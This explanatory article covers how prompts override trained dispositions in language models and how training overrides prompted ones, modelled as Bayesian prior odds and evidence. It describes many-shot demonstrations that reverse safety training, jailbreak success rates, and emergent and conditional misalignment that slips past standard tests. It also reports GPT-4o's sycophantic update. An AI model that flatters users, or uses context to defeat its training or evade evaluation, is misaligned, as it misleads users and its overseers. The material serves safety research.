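# Overriding trained dispositions with prompts, and prompted dispositions with training

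## What it means for a prompt or for training to override a disposition

A large language model takes in text, called the context, and continues it with a response, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. How likely each response is depends on the context and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. People can therefore change a model's behavior by training it further, which changes the weights, or by changing the prompt, which changes only the context.

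Prompts and training can push a model toward conflicting behavior. A company may find that its model picked up a bad habit in training, and write an instruction to suppress the habit instead of retraining. Another may find that a certain kind of prompt reliably produces harmful answers from an otherwise well-behaved model, and train the model until the prompt stops working. Researchers want to know how often each attempt succeeds and what remains in the model afterwards, because a habit that has only been suppressed may come back.

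### Dispositions as conditional probabilities

In everyday speech, a disposition is a tendency, such as the tendency of glass to break. The term has an exact meaning for a language model because the model is a set of probabilities. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) describes such a model as a family of conditional distributions P(Y | X), where X is the prompt and Y is the output.

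A disposition, then, is a model's tendency to respond in a certain way across a range of inputs, stated as a probability given a context. Write θ for the weights, c for the fixed part of the context (an instruction at the top, say), x for a user's message, and B for the set of responses that count as the behavior. The disposition is

D(θ, c) = the average, over messages x, of P_θ(response in B | c, x).

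The number depends on the chosen range of messages and the chosen rule for what falls in B. In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) use nearly this formula for personas, the consistent characters that a model's responses express. A second model grades how strongly each response shows the persona, from 0 to 4, instead of applying a yes-or-no rule. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, averaged about 3.8 for impoliteness under system prompts that asked for it.

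A model's dispositions should be measured by observing its behavior rather than by asking about its character. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) measures how likely a model is to pick the action that shows a trait, such as the empathetic action over the detached one, out of concern that self-reported traits may not carry over to behavior.

The usual measure for harmful requests is the attack success rate, the share of requests that the model answers harmfully, as judged by a person or another model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that success rates from different studies are often not comparable, because the studies use different requests, judges or ways of counting repeated attempts.

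### Dispositions from training

A trained disposition appears without a special prompt because training changed the model's weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token over as many as 5.9 trillion tokens of text. Two shorter rounds follow, one weighted towards code, mathematics and general knowledge, the other towards long documents. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the rounds before post-training took about 47 days and post-training took about 9. According to Li and colleagues, pretraining leaves a model with a broad repertoire of characters, and post-training makes a helpful assistant the default without erasing the others.

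Post-training usually combines several methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token prediction on example conversations. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that developers normally mask out the prompt, so that the model learns to predict the responses and not the users' questions.
- Preference optimization works from pairs of responses, one better and one worse. The method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), known as DPO, trains the model on such preferences with a simple loss function and needs no reinforcement learning.
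- Reinforcement learning works on the model's own attempts. In the outline that OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives, the developer presents a prompt, the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated ones more likely.

Any of these methods can train all of a model's weights or only a small set of added ones. The technique in *LoRA* (2021) freezes the pretrained weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to each layer. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, it cut trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 and performed about as well as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters therefore reduce the computing resources needed to give a model a new disposition for an experiment.

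Fine-tuning raises the probability of certain responses to certain prompts, but its objective does not determine how the model responds to other prompts. The change can extend to prompts very different from those in the training data. Emergent misalignment, for example, is broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% before the training.

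### Dispositions from context

A prompted disposition appears only while certain text is in the context. That text is usually the system prompt, which the deployer places before the conversation. Lambert writes that a system prompt can supply background facts, such as the date, and patch behaviors, for example by telling the model to always answer in the style of a pirate. The prompt template surrounds the system prompt and every user message with fixed text and special tokens that mark where each message begins and whose it is. A prompt can also contain demonstrations, or shots, which are example exchanges for the model to imitate. For example, a dozen exchanges in which an assistant answers rudely make another rude answer more likely, even without an instruction to be rude.

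Until March 2026, ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which used a system prompt that asked for playful language. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that this personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Its responses therefore mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often as other responses did.

The prompt was only part of the cause. During reinforcement learning, the reward for the Nerdy personality happened to favor creature metaphors. OpenAI applied that reward only to samples with the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of goblins and gremlins increased during training by nearly the same proportion in samples without it.

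Researchers can make the same transfer on purpose with a method called context distillation. Betley and colleagues had a model continue number sequences under a system prompt that told it to be evil, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences without that instruction. The resulting models gave misaligned answers without the instruction in context, most often when the question's format resembled the training data.

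A prompted trait may differ from the same trait produced by training. In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026), models prompted to be paranoid treated paranoia as a task to perform and interrupted the performance with safety disclaimers. Models that acquired the pattern through fine-tuning answered directly, without disclaimers. A scoring rule based only on the presence of paranoid statements would not distinguish the two groups.

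### The two contests

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to be rude, and it insults nearly everyone when it has no system prompt. The developer then uses a system prompt to tell it to be polite. This changes c but leaves the weights θ fixed. The drop in the rate of rude answers measures how far the prompt overrides the trained disposition. On the Bayesian view, training sets the prior odds of rudeness, and the prompt is evidence that shifts them.

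Suppose a system prompt asks an ordinary polite model to be rude, and the model complies. If the developer then trains it to stay polite under that prompt, c stays fixed and θ changes. This is training against a prompted disposition. The model became rude because earlier training taught it to follow instructions, and the developer wants to keep that disposition, so the new training has to teach an exception to it.

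In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and fueled their anger. Three days after the rollout began, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly removed much of the effect. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Restoring old weights is also more reliable than new training, because the earlier version never received the update, but it is only possible if the developer kept a model from before the problem started.

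### Override, removal and the packed glass

Overriding a disposition means stopping it from showing in some context, whether or not it remains in the model. Removing it means changing the model so that no tested context brings it back.

Philosophers draw a similar distinction for ordinary objects, between blocking a disposition and removing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) discusses an example from Johnston and Bird, in which a fragile glass inside protective packing does not break when struck. On the usual view, the glass is as fragile as ever, and the packing, which Johnston calls a masker, only blocks the process that would lead from the blow to the breaking. By contrast, David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) mentions glass-blowers who anneal a new joint to make it less fragile, a change that unwrapping the glass cannot undo.

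A prompt can suppress a disposition but can't remove it, because the weights don't change. Without the prompt, the model would behave as it did before. When employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found that it was mentioning goblins again, the company added an instruction against it. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the instruction also forbade mentions of gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without those lines, for users who want the creatures back. The company tried to remove the disposition itself through training, by dropping the reward signal and filtering creature words out of the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training too early to benefit.

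Training is harder to classify than a prompt because it changes the model itself. It may change the source of the behavior, as annealing relieves the stresses that make a glass fragile. It may also leave the source intact and add something to the weights that blocks the behavior in the contexts that training covered. Philosophers disagree about whether an object can have a disposition and also a built-in property that cancels it. Choi argues that a glass is not fragile if an inner property would make it lose its fragile structure the moment it was struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Clarke and Fara among those who disagree.

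Choi and Gundersen dissent even about the ordinary packed glass, which they think is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. For language models, this disagreement matters little as long as everyone states the context. A rude model with a system prompt instructing it to be polite has a low probability of rudeness with that prompt and a high probability without one. Both probabilities are facts about the model, and the practical question is whether anyone can remove the prompt.

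### Why a clean test cannot tell them apart

A test samples the contexts a model might face, and its result holds for contexts of that kind. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) makes the general point that outputs under sampled conditions do not uniquely identify the dispositions behind them. Invented figures for the polite model, before and after training against the rude prompt, illustrate this.

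| Share of rude answers | Before training | After training: removed | After training: only overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The rude prompt used in training | 95% | 1% | 1% |
| A rude prompt in new words | 95% | 1% | 60% |

A tester who leaves out the system prompt sees 0% in every column and can't tell whether the training had any effect. Using the prompt from training reveals an effect, but only the new wording shows whether the training removed the disposition or overrode it, and a tester has to think of trying it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in real fine-tuned models, which passed standard questions but gave misaligned answers when a prompt contained cues from the training data.

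One context that brings the behavior back therefore refutes the claim that it was removed, but failing to find such a context doesn't prove the claim, however many are tested. Sampling error adds uncertainty, since zero rude answers in 100 independent tries is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of almost 3%.

Li and colleagues formalize the ideal by defining a persona as inaccessible in a model if its expected expression stays below a small tolerance for every system prompt that requests it and every question that gives it a chance to appear. Nobody can test every prompt, so their benchmark combines 50 new questions with five new wordings of the instruction, giving 250 contexts for each persona. Even on this finite test, several existing methods for making models forget failed on the impolite Llama model. NPO made the model much less likely to reproduce its original rude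 replies but hardly less rude. Its score rose from 5.3 to 8.5, on a scale where 100 means the persona is gone. Another method, GA, reached 73.7, but rudeness had become rare because the model could barely answer at all, and the quality of its answers fell to 1.1 out of 100.

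## Trained dispositions as prior odds and prompts as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence, lets us compare the effects of training and prompting. Suppose a model has a rude mode and a polite mode. Training determines how probable each mode is before a conversation begins, and the text in the context then counts as evidence for one or the other. This description works even if the model doesn't literally contain two modes, as long as its outputs have roughly the probabilities they would have if it did.

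### From two modes to a sum of log-odds

Write π for the prior probability of the rude mode. Without any special context, the probability of a response y to a message x is a mixture of what the two modes would produce:

P(y | x) = π · P(y | x, rude) + (1 − π) · P(y | x, polite).

Now put a context C in front of the message. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of the rude mode by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of C under the rude mode divided by its probability under the polite mode:

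P(rude | C) / P(polite | C) = [π / (1 − π)] × [P(C | rude) / P(C | polite)].

If C consists of n demonstrations, its likelihood is a product with one factor for each demonstration. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds after n demonstrations = ln[π / (1 − π)] + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ.

Here eᵢ is the log-likelihood ratio of demonstration i, given the demonstrations before it. The two modes are equally probable when the log-odds are zero, and the polite mode is more probable when they are negative.

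Evidence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. A demonstration worth 0.5 nats is about 1.65 times as probable under the rude mode as under the polite one. Suppose the rude mode starts at a probability of 0.001, or log-odds of about −6.9, and each rude demonstration adds 0.5 nats. It then takes 14 demonstrations to reach even odds, because 6.9 / 0.5 is just under 14. If further training lowers the starting probability to one in a million, the log-odds start at about −13.8 and it takes 28 demonstrations.

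If training cuts the prior a thousandfold, the person writing the prompt therefore needs only 14 more demonstrations to offset it. To keep the rude mode below even odds after 256 such demonstrations, training would have to lower its prior to about 10⁻⁵⁶, which is too small for any developer to confirm by sampling answers.

Evidence can also favor the trained disposition. A system prompt that asks for politeness and is worth 3 nats would raise the number of rude demonstrations needed from 14 to 20, and polite demonstrations also subtract from the sum. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, write out the same sum for a safe and a harmful mode in models that take both images and text. They treat safety training as lowering the harmful mode's prior, but never to zero, and use harmless demonstrations as counter-evidence.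 Adding eight of these to every prompt lowered one Qwen3-VL model's average benchmark score on ordinary tasks from 79.1 to 76.8, so they add them only when a separate detector is unsure whether the input is harmful. They also subtract a term for redundancy, since two very similar demonstrations supply less evidence than two independent ones.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether two modes describe the model's behavior well by fitting clusters to the internal activations of Qwen3-VL-8B under different contexts. Two clusters balanced fit and simplicity better than one, three or four. This is weak support for two modes, because the clusters could reflect differences between the contexts rather than two ways of behaving.

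An instruction is also evidence, but its weight is harder to guess than a demonstration's. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) compared telling a model a coin's bias with showing it example flips in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. Models without instruction tuning mostly gave heads a probability of 60 to 80%, whatever bias they were told. Instruction-tuned models made somewhat better use of the statement, mainly when it said that the coin always or never landed on heads. Example flips worked better. In Llama-3.1-8B, just three flips made the predictions much more accurate, though even 100 did not bring them fully to the true bias. The difference between the two kinds of model suggests that training partly determines how much weight an instruction carries as evidence.

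### What training can change

Under the formula, training can make a behavior rarer in several ways, and each has a different effect on the curve of the behavior's frequency against the number of demonstrations. Training can lower the prior. It can make the demonstrations weaker evidence, either because the two modes come to assign them more similar probabilities or because the model updates less on each one. It can also change the rude mode itself, so that even a model certain to be in that mode gives fewer rude answers.

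The table works out these cases for the example above. It assumes that the polite mode is never rude and, except in the last row, that the rude mode always is.

| Effect of the training | No demonstrations | 14 | 28 | 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 52% | 99.9% | ~100% |
| Prior cut to one in a million | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 55% | ~100% |
| Evidence per demonstration halved | 0.1% | 3% | 52% | 99.9% |
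| Evidence per demonstration cut to zero | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Rude mode rude only 30% of the time | 0.03% | 16% | 30% | 30% |

On a plot of log-odds, a lower prior moves the line down without changing its slope, while weaker evidence makes the line flatter. Either change can put the point of even odds at 28 demonstrations, so we can't tell from that point alone which one happened. If the rude mode itself becomes rude less often, the curve flattens out at a lower level. This would probably weaken the evidence too, since a mode that is seldom rude gives rude demonstrations a lower probability.

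Training that only lowers the prior odds of a behavior overrides the disposition without removing it, because enough demonstrations in the prompt bring the behavior back. Training that reduces the evidence from demonstrations to zero comes closer to removing the disposition, but only for the kinds of demonstrations it covered. Instructions or other kinds of demonstrations might still provide evidence for the behavior.

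### The origin of the idea

The Bayesian reading began as an explanation of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, a 2023 survey, credits Xie, Liang and colleagues with the first such explanation. Their 2021 paper, *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, starts from the fact that a document usually keeps to one subject and format. A short biography, for instance, tends to go from name to nationality to occupation. To predict such text well, a model has to infer early on what kind of document it is reading. When a prompt lists several people with their nationalities, the same inference leads the model to give the next person's nationality.

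In the formal version, each training document has a hidden concept, drawn from a prior. A hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a token at each step, then generates the text from that concept. A model that fits these documents perfectly averages its predictions over all concepts, weighting each by its probability given the prompt. After n examples, a rival concept's weight relative to the true concept is proportional to exp(n · r), where r is the rival's average log-likelihood ratio per example, which is the same sum of log-odds divided by the number of examples. If r settles at a negative number, the rival's relative weight shrinks towards zero and the true concept dominates the prediction.

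The proof is difficult because prompts do not look like documents. A list of examples can jump from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi", which biographies rarely do, and each such jump adds noise to the inference. Xie and colleagues prove that predictions become optimal as the number of examples grows, provided that each example does more to distinguish the true concept from the alternatives than the jumps do to obscure it. Longer examples make this condition easier to meet.

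"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" tested its theory on small models trained on GINC, a set of artificial text generated from a mixture of five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training text came from a single concept, and also when the prompts used concepts absent from training. The second failure matters for removing behaviors because, in this theory, examples select among behaviors that a model already has. A behavior with a prior of exactly zero could therefore never return, whatever the prompt. But before post-training begins, pretraining has already given many unwanted behaviors a prior above zero.

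The theorem covers an ideal predictor of a particular kind of artificial text. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that it does not establish that arbitrary natural-language prompts work this way, and that such results do not show that gradient training is a Bayesian update over the weights. "Training sets the prior" therefore describes how the finished model responds to context, not what happens during training. Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) similarly say in *Elicitation without Backpropagation* that the description is exact for an idealized transformer (the standard architecture of language models) trained on data with this two-stage structure, and approximate for one with finite data and training.

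### A scaling law with a prior in it

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned the idea into a curve that can be fitted to measurements. It gives the expected probability of the demonstrated response after n demonstrations:

p(n) = [ρ₊ · P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋ · P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊ · P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋ · P₋^(Kn)].

- ρ₊ is the prior probability of the demonstrated behavior, and ρ₋ is the prior of the alternatives.
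- P₊ is the probability that the demonstrated behavior gives to its own examples. P₋ is the probability that the alternatives give to those examples.
- K is the efficiency of in-context learning, or how much of a full Bayesian update one demonstration produces. It allows for examples that are several tokens long or more informative than others.

The formula is an average of P₊ and P₋, weighted by how probable each behavior is after n demonstrations. The log-odds of the two weights are ln(ρ₊ / ρ₋) + Kn · ln(P₊ / P₋), so in the example above K · ln(P₊ / P₋) is 0.5. With many demonstrations the curve approaches P₊, which need not be close to 1.

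The derivation assumes that all demonstrations are identical, which suits average curves better than single prompts. The measured curve eventually settles at P₊ but never shows P₋ by itself, so P₋ can only be estimated indirectly. This makes a fitted P₋ or K less reliable than a fitted P₊. Arora and colleagues limit the problem by making several of the unobserved probabilities share one value.

#### Small models with a known prior

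Arora and colleagues first trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on GINC text, drawn equally from five hidden Markov models. They therefore knew the true prior and could check the fitted one against it. The fitted prior was noisy but roughly equal across the five. Longer examples gave a higher K, as expected if K measures how informative an example is.

They then continued training on text from only one of the five, using supervised fine-tuning. The fitted prior stayed spread out until a certain amount of fine-tuning, then moved abruptly onto the favored process. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before this happened. Light fine-tuning produced an override, in the terms used above, because it changed the prior strongly but left the models' knowledge of the other four processes mostly intact. Heavier fine-tuning also began to damage the disposition itself, lowering the probabilities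 that the models gave to correct continuations of those four.

DPO disturbed the likelihoods more. In each training pair, the preferred text came from the favored process and the rejected text from one of the others. The fitted probabilities fell for all five processes, including the favored one. This is a known weakness of DPO, which rewards a wider gap between the two responses even if both become less likely. After heavy DPO, every candidate curve fitted worse, including the Bayesian one, so the fitted parameters are less reliable.

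#### Llama before and after instruction tuning

To test whether any of this carries over to full-sized models, Arora and colleagues compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The Base version has only had pretraining, and the Instruct version has also had post-training. The tasks included multiple-choice reasoning, three tests for undesirable personality traits, and a set of harmful requests with demonstrations of compliance.

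Instruct had lower fitted priors than Base for the harmful behavior and for all three traits. But with enough demonstrations, the probability of each unsafe behavior rose until it leveled off in both models. Arora and colleagues conclude that real instruction tuning changes the prior over behaviors but not the knowledge of how to carry them out, possibly because it uses far less computation than pretraining.

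That conclusion rests on one pair of 8-billion-parameter models. It also depends on the amount of training, since the small models in the same study lost knowledge of the disfavored processes after heavy fine-tuning. The later section on training against behavior elicited by many demonstrations covers tests on larger production models.

#### When training changes the updating

Fine-tuning can also change how well a model combines evidence. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies three versions of Gemma-2 9B on a task in which an assistant recommends one of three flights to a user with hidden preferences. After each of five rounds, the assistant learns which flight the user wanted. One version had no training on the task, another had trained on the users' true choices, and a third had trained on the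 recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, including the wrong ones.

The version trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations matched that assistant 84% of the time, against 69% for the version trained on true choices. The model without fine-tuning was near chance (one in three). Simple classifiers applied to the models' middle layers recovered the prior, the update and the posterior from both fine-tuned versions, but more accurately from the Bayesian-trained one. When Tsvilodub and colleagues copied the Bayesian-trained version's internal beliefs into the other version, the recipient's recommendations became more Bayesian but remained less so than those of the Bayesian-trained version. The two versions therefore differed both in their beliefs and in how they turned beliefs into choices. A fitted K combines these differences into one number, so it cannot be used to separate them.

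### How well the Bayesian curve fits

A curve with meaningful parameters is useful only if it describes the data at least as well as a curve without them. Arora and colleagues compared their curve with a power law, a bounded power law and a logistic curve. The errors below are root-mean-square errors divided by the average measured probability. The extrapolation test fitted each curve to the first 5% of the points and measured its error on the rest.

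| Curve | Small models, all points | Small models, extrapolation | Seven Gemma and Llama models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |

On the real models, which ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the four curves perform almost equally well, with the logistic curve slightly ahead. The Bayesian curve has a clear advantage only in extrapolation on artificial data, and that advantage depends on the shared values. Without them, the Bayesian curve has the highest extrapolation error, at 0.182.

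The rival curves also differ in how they assume evidence accumulates. They depend on the logarithm of the number of demonstrations, so going from 10 to 20 demonstrations counts about as much as going from 100 to 200, whereas the Bayesian sum gives every demonstration of equal strength the same weight. Curves built on these two assumptions can agree over the measured range and diverge beyond it, so the 14 and 28 in the worked example follow from the Bayesian assumption and have not been confirmed by the fits. Arora and colleagues write that their results are compatible with a Bayesian reading, but they do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

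### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

Testing one consequence of the Bayesian account requires no curve fitting. If demonstrations are independent examples of one behavior, their order should not matter, because their evidence adds up and a sum is the same in any order. But order does affect language models. In the GINC experiments of Xie and colleagues, rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%.

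Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested a related condition, the martingale property, in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* Suppose a model has seen 50 flips of a coin and predicts the next one. If it first makes up 25 more flips and adds them to its context, its prediction should stay the same on average, because the made-up flips contain no new information about the coin. If the average prediction changes, the model has treated the flips it made up as evidence about the coin.

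Falck and colleagues ran the test on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and several GPT models up to GPT-4. With 25 invented flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, and GPT-4 was the main exception. With 100 invented flips, violations were more frequent. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed even with a short invented sequence. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on an invented medical task written in words. They conclude that the hypothesis of Bayesian in-context learning is false, but note that they used only small artificial datasets.

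Even a good approximation can be expected to fail sometimes on long sequences. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 63% chance of going wrong at least once in 100 steps. Conflicts between prompts and training also seldom involve long stretches of data the model generated itself. They usually involve one response to a context that someone else wrote. Sensitivity to order is the more troubling result in that case, because it means that the number of demonstrations alone does not determine the outcome.

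Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that these violations rule out exact Bayesian prediction and measure how far models fall short of it. They calculate the extra surprise, in bits, of a model's prediction for the next item compared with a Bayesian predictor's. After 256 examples of a random binary sequence, the gap was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits for Qwen2.5-14B. The models' predictions were also closer to those of a Bayesian predictor than to those of one that copies the frequencies seen so far. The difference was largest with few examples, when copying gives zero probability to anything not yet seen. The scores apply to simple sequences, and Chlon and colleagues do not claim that models are literally Bayesian.

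#### Departures that would change the prediction

How a model departs from Bayesian updating matters more for predicting overrides than whether it departs at all. Gupta and colleagues switched a coin's bias from 75% heads to 25% heads halfway through 100 flips and tracked the models' predictions. An ordinary Bayesian update fitted the general shape of the predictions, but an update that gradually discounts old flips fitted better, in some cases almost perfectly. Most of the remaining error came from the models' starting bias towards heads, not from how they updated.

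Suppose we apply such a discount to the rude model, so that each new demonstration reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 5% but leaves the prior alone. At 0.5 nats each, the demonstrations can never add up to more than 10 nats. A prior of 0.001 would then be overcome after 23 demonstrations instead of 14, but a prior of one in a million would never be overcome. If the prior fades at the same rate, as it does in the filter that Gupta and colleagues fitted, the two priors would be overcome after 11 and 17 demonstrations. Lowering the prior can therefore stop demonstrations altogether if the prior doesn't fade, but only delays them slightly if it does.

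Models can also give evidence too much weight. *BayesBench* (2026) showed models 100 coin flips, one per turn, and compared their predictions with the exact answer. Predictions usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to the middle, while larger ones frequently moved too far towards 0 or 1. If the same held for demonstrations of a behavior, larger models would adopt the behavior after fewer demonstrations than an ideal Bayesian with the same prior would need.

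The newest tests ask models to state their beliefs as probabilities. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested models on an animal guessing game and an invented science of proteins, in which they could calculate the correct posterior. Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models strayed from Bayes' rule after a few pieces of evidence, and their final success fell at least 30% short of an ideal Bayesian's. With reasoning, recent open models came close to the exact answer on the simpler protein problems. On problems with no exact formula, Gemini-2.5-Pro matched the ideal Bayesian's performance only when it ran code.

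Those results concern beliefs that a model calculates and reports. A model that can calculate a correct posterior when asked may still become too rude, or not rude enough, when its prompt is full of rude examples. Testing the account on dispositions requires measuring the behavior itself as the context grows.

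## Measuring a disposition by the amount of context that reverses it

Two models can pass a politeness test and still differ greatly in how likely they are to be rude. If one is rude in one in a thousand conversations and the other in one in a million, 100 test conversations with each will usually contain no rude answers. Researchers can tell such models apart by putting rude demonstrations in the prompt and counting how many it takes to make each model as likely to be rude as polite, a number called the transition point.

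### The procedure

1. Choose a behavior and its opposite, and a rule for sorting responses into the two.
2. Collect demonstrations of the opposite behavior. For each number of demonstrations, build many prompts with different selections in different orders.
3. Measure how often the model shows the opposite behavior on new messages, and convert the average probability to log-odds.
4. Plot the log-odds against the number of demonstrations and find where the curve crosses zero.

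For yes-or-no questions, researchers can read the probability directly from the model's next-token probabilities. For longer answers, they must sample many responses and grade them. This method works best near the transition point, where 100 responses are enough to estimate the probability to within about 10 percentage points.

At the transition point, the evidence from the demonstrations cancels the prior log-odds described in the previous section. The transition point therefore depends on both the strength of the trained disposition and how much each demonstration moves the model. A model that learns poorly from its context will have a high transition point even if its politeness is weak.

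A transition point also shows that the model can still produce the opposite behavior, so training has at most overridden it. If the curve never crosses zero, the result is only a lower bound on the transition point, because the crossing might lie beyond the largest number tested. Because the procedure averages over messages, it can't distinguish a model that is rude half the time on every subject from one that is always rude about half of all subjects and never about the rest.

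### A curve for demonstrations and steering

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) fitted a curve that one can use to calculate the transition point. They combined demonstrations with activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's activations as it processes a prompt. They found the direction for a persona by averaging the activations at one layer over answers that match the persona and subtracting the average over answers that do not.

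Their equation for the log-odds of the persona is

log-odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α).

- N is the number of demonstrations, and m is the steering strength, which is negative when steering pushes away from the persona.
- b is the log-odds with no demonstrations and no steering, which the model treats as the prior.
- a is the effect of one unit of steering.
- γ is the scale of the evidence from demonstrations, and α is how quickly each further demonstration loses value.

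The power of N comes from earlier findings about long prompts, in which the benefit of the nth example shrinks roughly as n^(−α). If the nth demonstration adds A·n^(−α) nats, then N of them add about A/(1−α) · N^(1−α), and γ stands for the constant in front. With α at zero, every demonstration counts equally and the equation reduces to the plain sum of the previous section. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the transition point:

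N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α)).

#### The experiment

Bigelow and colleagues used questionnaires for five personas that post-training suppresses: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each questionnaire has 1,000 questions asking whether the model would make a given statement. The answer that matches the persona is "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the other half, so a model can't score highly by always answering "yes".

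The main tests used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each persona, Bigelow and colleagues tested 25 different numbers of demonstrations, from 0 to 128, at each of 29 steering strengths, with 100 random sequences per combination. They then fitted the four parameters to the resulting 725 averages for each persona and model.

As the number of demonstrations increased, the persona's probability rose slowly, then quickly, then leveled off. Steering towards the persona shifted this curve towards fewer demonstrations, and steering away shifted it towards more. To test the predictions, Bigelow and colleagues repeatedly left out about three neighboring steering strengths, fitted the equation to the rest and predicted the missing values. Averaged over the five personas, predicted and measured probabilities correlated at 0.98 for Llama and Qwen and 0.97 for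 Gemma. Predicted and measured transition points correlated at 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen.

These correlations show that the equation can fill in values at steering strengths left out of the fit, but not that it can predict a new persona's transition point, because a, b, γ and α were free to differ for every persona and model. High correlations are also easier to reach when many points are close to 1, as they were here after the persona had taken over. The equation describes averages over many prompts, and it fits individual prompts less well.

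A transition can come late for reasons other than a strong prior. For example, Llama needed more demonstrations for narcissism than for the other personas, but it also responded less to steering for narcissism. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the narcissism examples carry a weaker signal of the persona, which would slow the change regardless of how strongly training had suppressed the trait.

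Model size also complicates comparisons. Llama-3.1-70B began to match the personas after only a few examples, far sooner than most of the smaller models. Its prior may have been weaker, or each example may have moved it more. Coin-flip experiments don't settle which explanation is more likely. The larger models in *BayesBench* often overreacted to evidence, but Gupta and colleagues found no clear benefit from size in Pythia models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The 12-billion-parameter model mostly tracked the coin's bias less accurately than smaller ones.

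### How diminishing evidence changes the count

If later demonstrations add less evidence than earlier ones, reversing a stronger prior takes far more context than the plain sum implies. The rude mode from the previous section has a prior of 0.001, or log-odds of −6.9. Suppose N rude demonstrations supply √N nats of evidence, which corresponds to γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The first demonstration adds 1 nat, the second 0.41 and the 48th only 0.07. Reaching even odds requires √N to be 6.9, which takes 48 demonstrations. With a prior of one in a million, √N has to reach 13.8, which takes 191 demonstrations.

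| Prior probability of rudeness | Transition point at 0.5 nats per demonstration | Transition point with evidence of √N |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 14 | 48 |
| One in a million | 28 | 191 |
| One in a billion | 42 | 430 |
| 0.001, with all evidence halved | 28 | 191 |

Doubling the prior log-odds multiplies the transition point by 2^(1/(1−α)), which is a factor of four when α = 0.5. A model with a transition point four times as high as another's might therefore have a prior only twice as strong in log-odds. Under either assumption, halving the evidence has the same effect on the transition point as doubling the prior log-odds, so a researcher needs the rest of the curve to tell the two apart.

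The difference in growth rates matters to a developer who wants training to withstand long prompts. If each demonstration adds 0.5 nats of evidence, resisting 256 demonstrations requires a prior of about 10⁻⁵⁶. If the evidence grows as √N, 256 demonstrations supply only 16 nats, and a prior of about one in ten million is enough. The persona experiments can't show which growth rate holds for very long prompts, because they stopped at 128 demonstrations and the models had often switched well before then.

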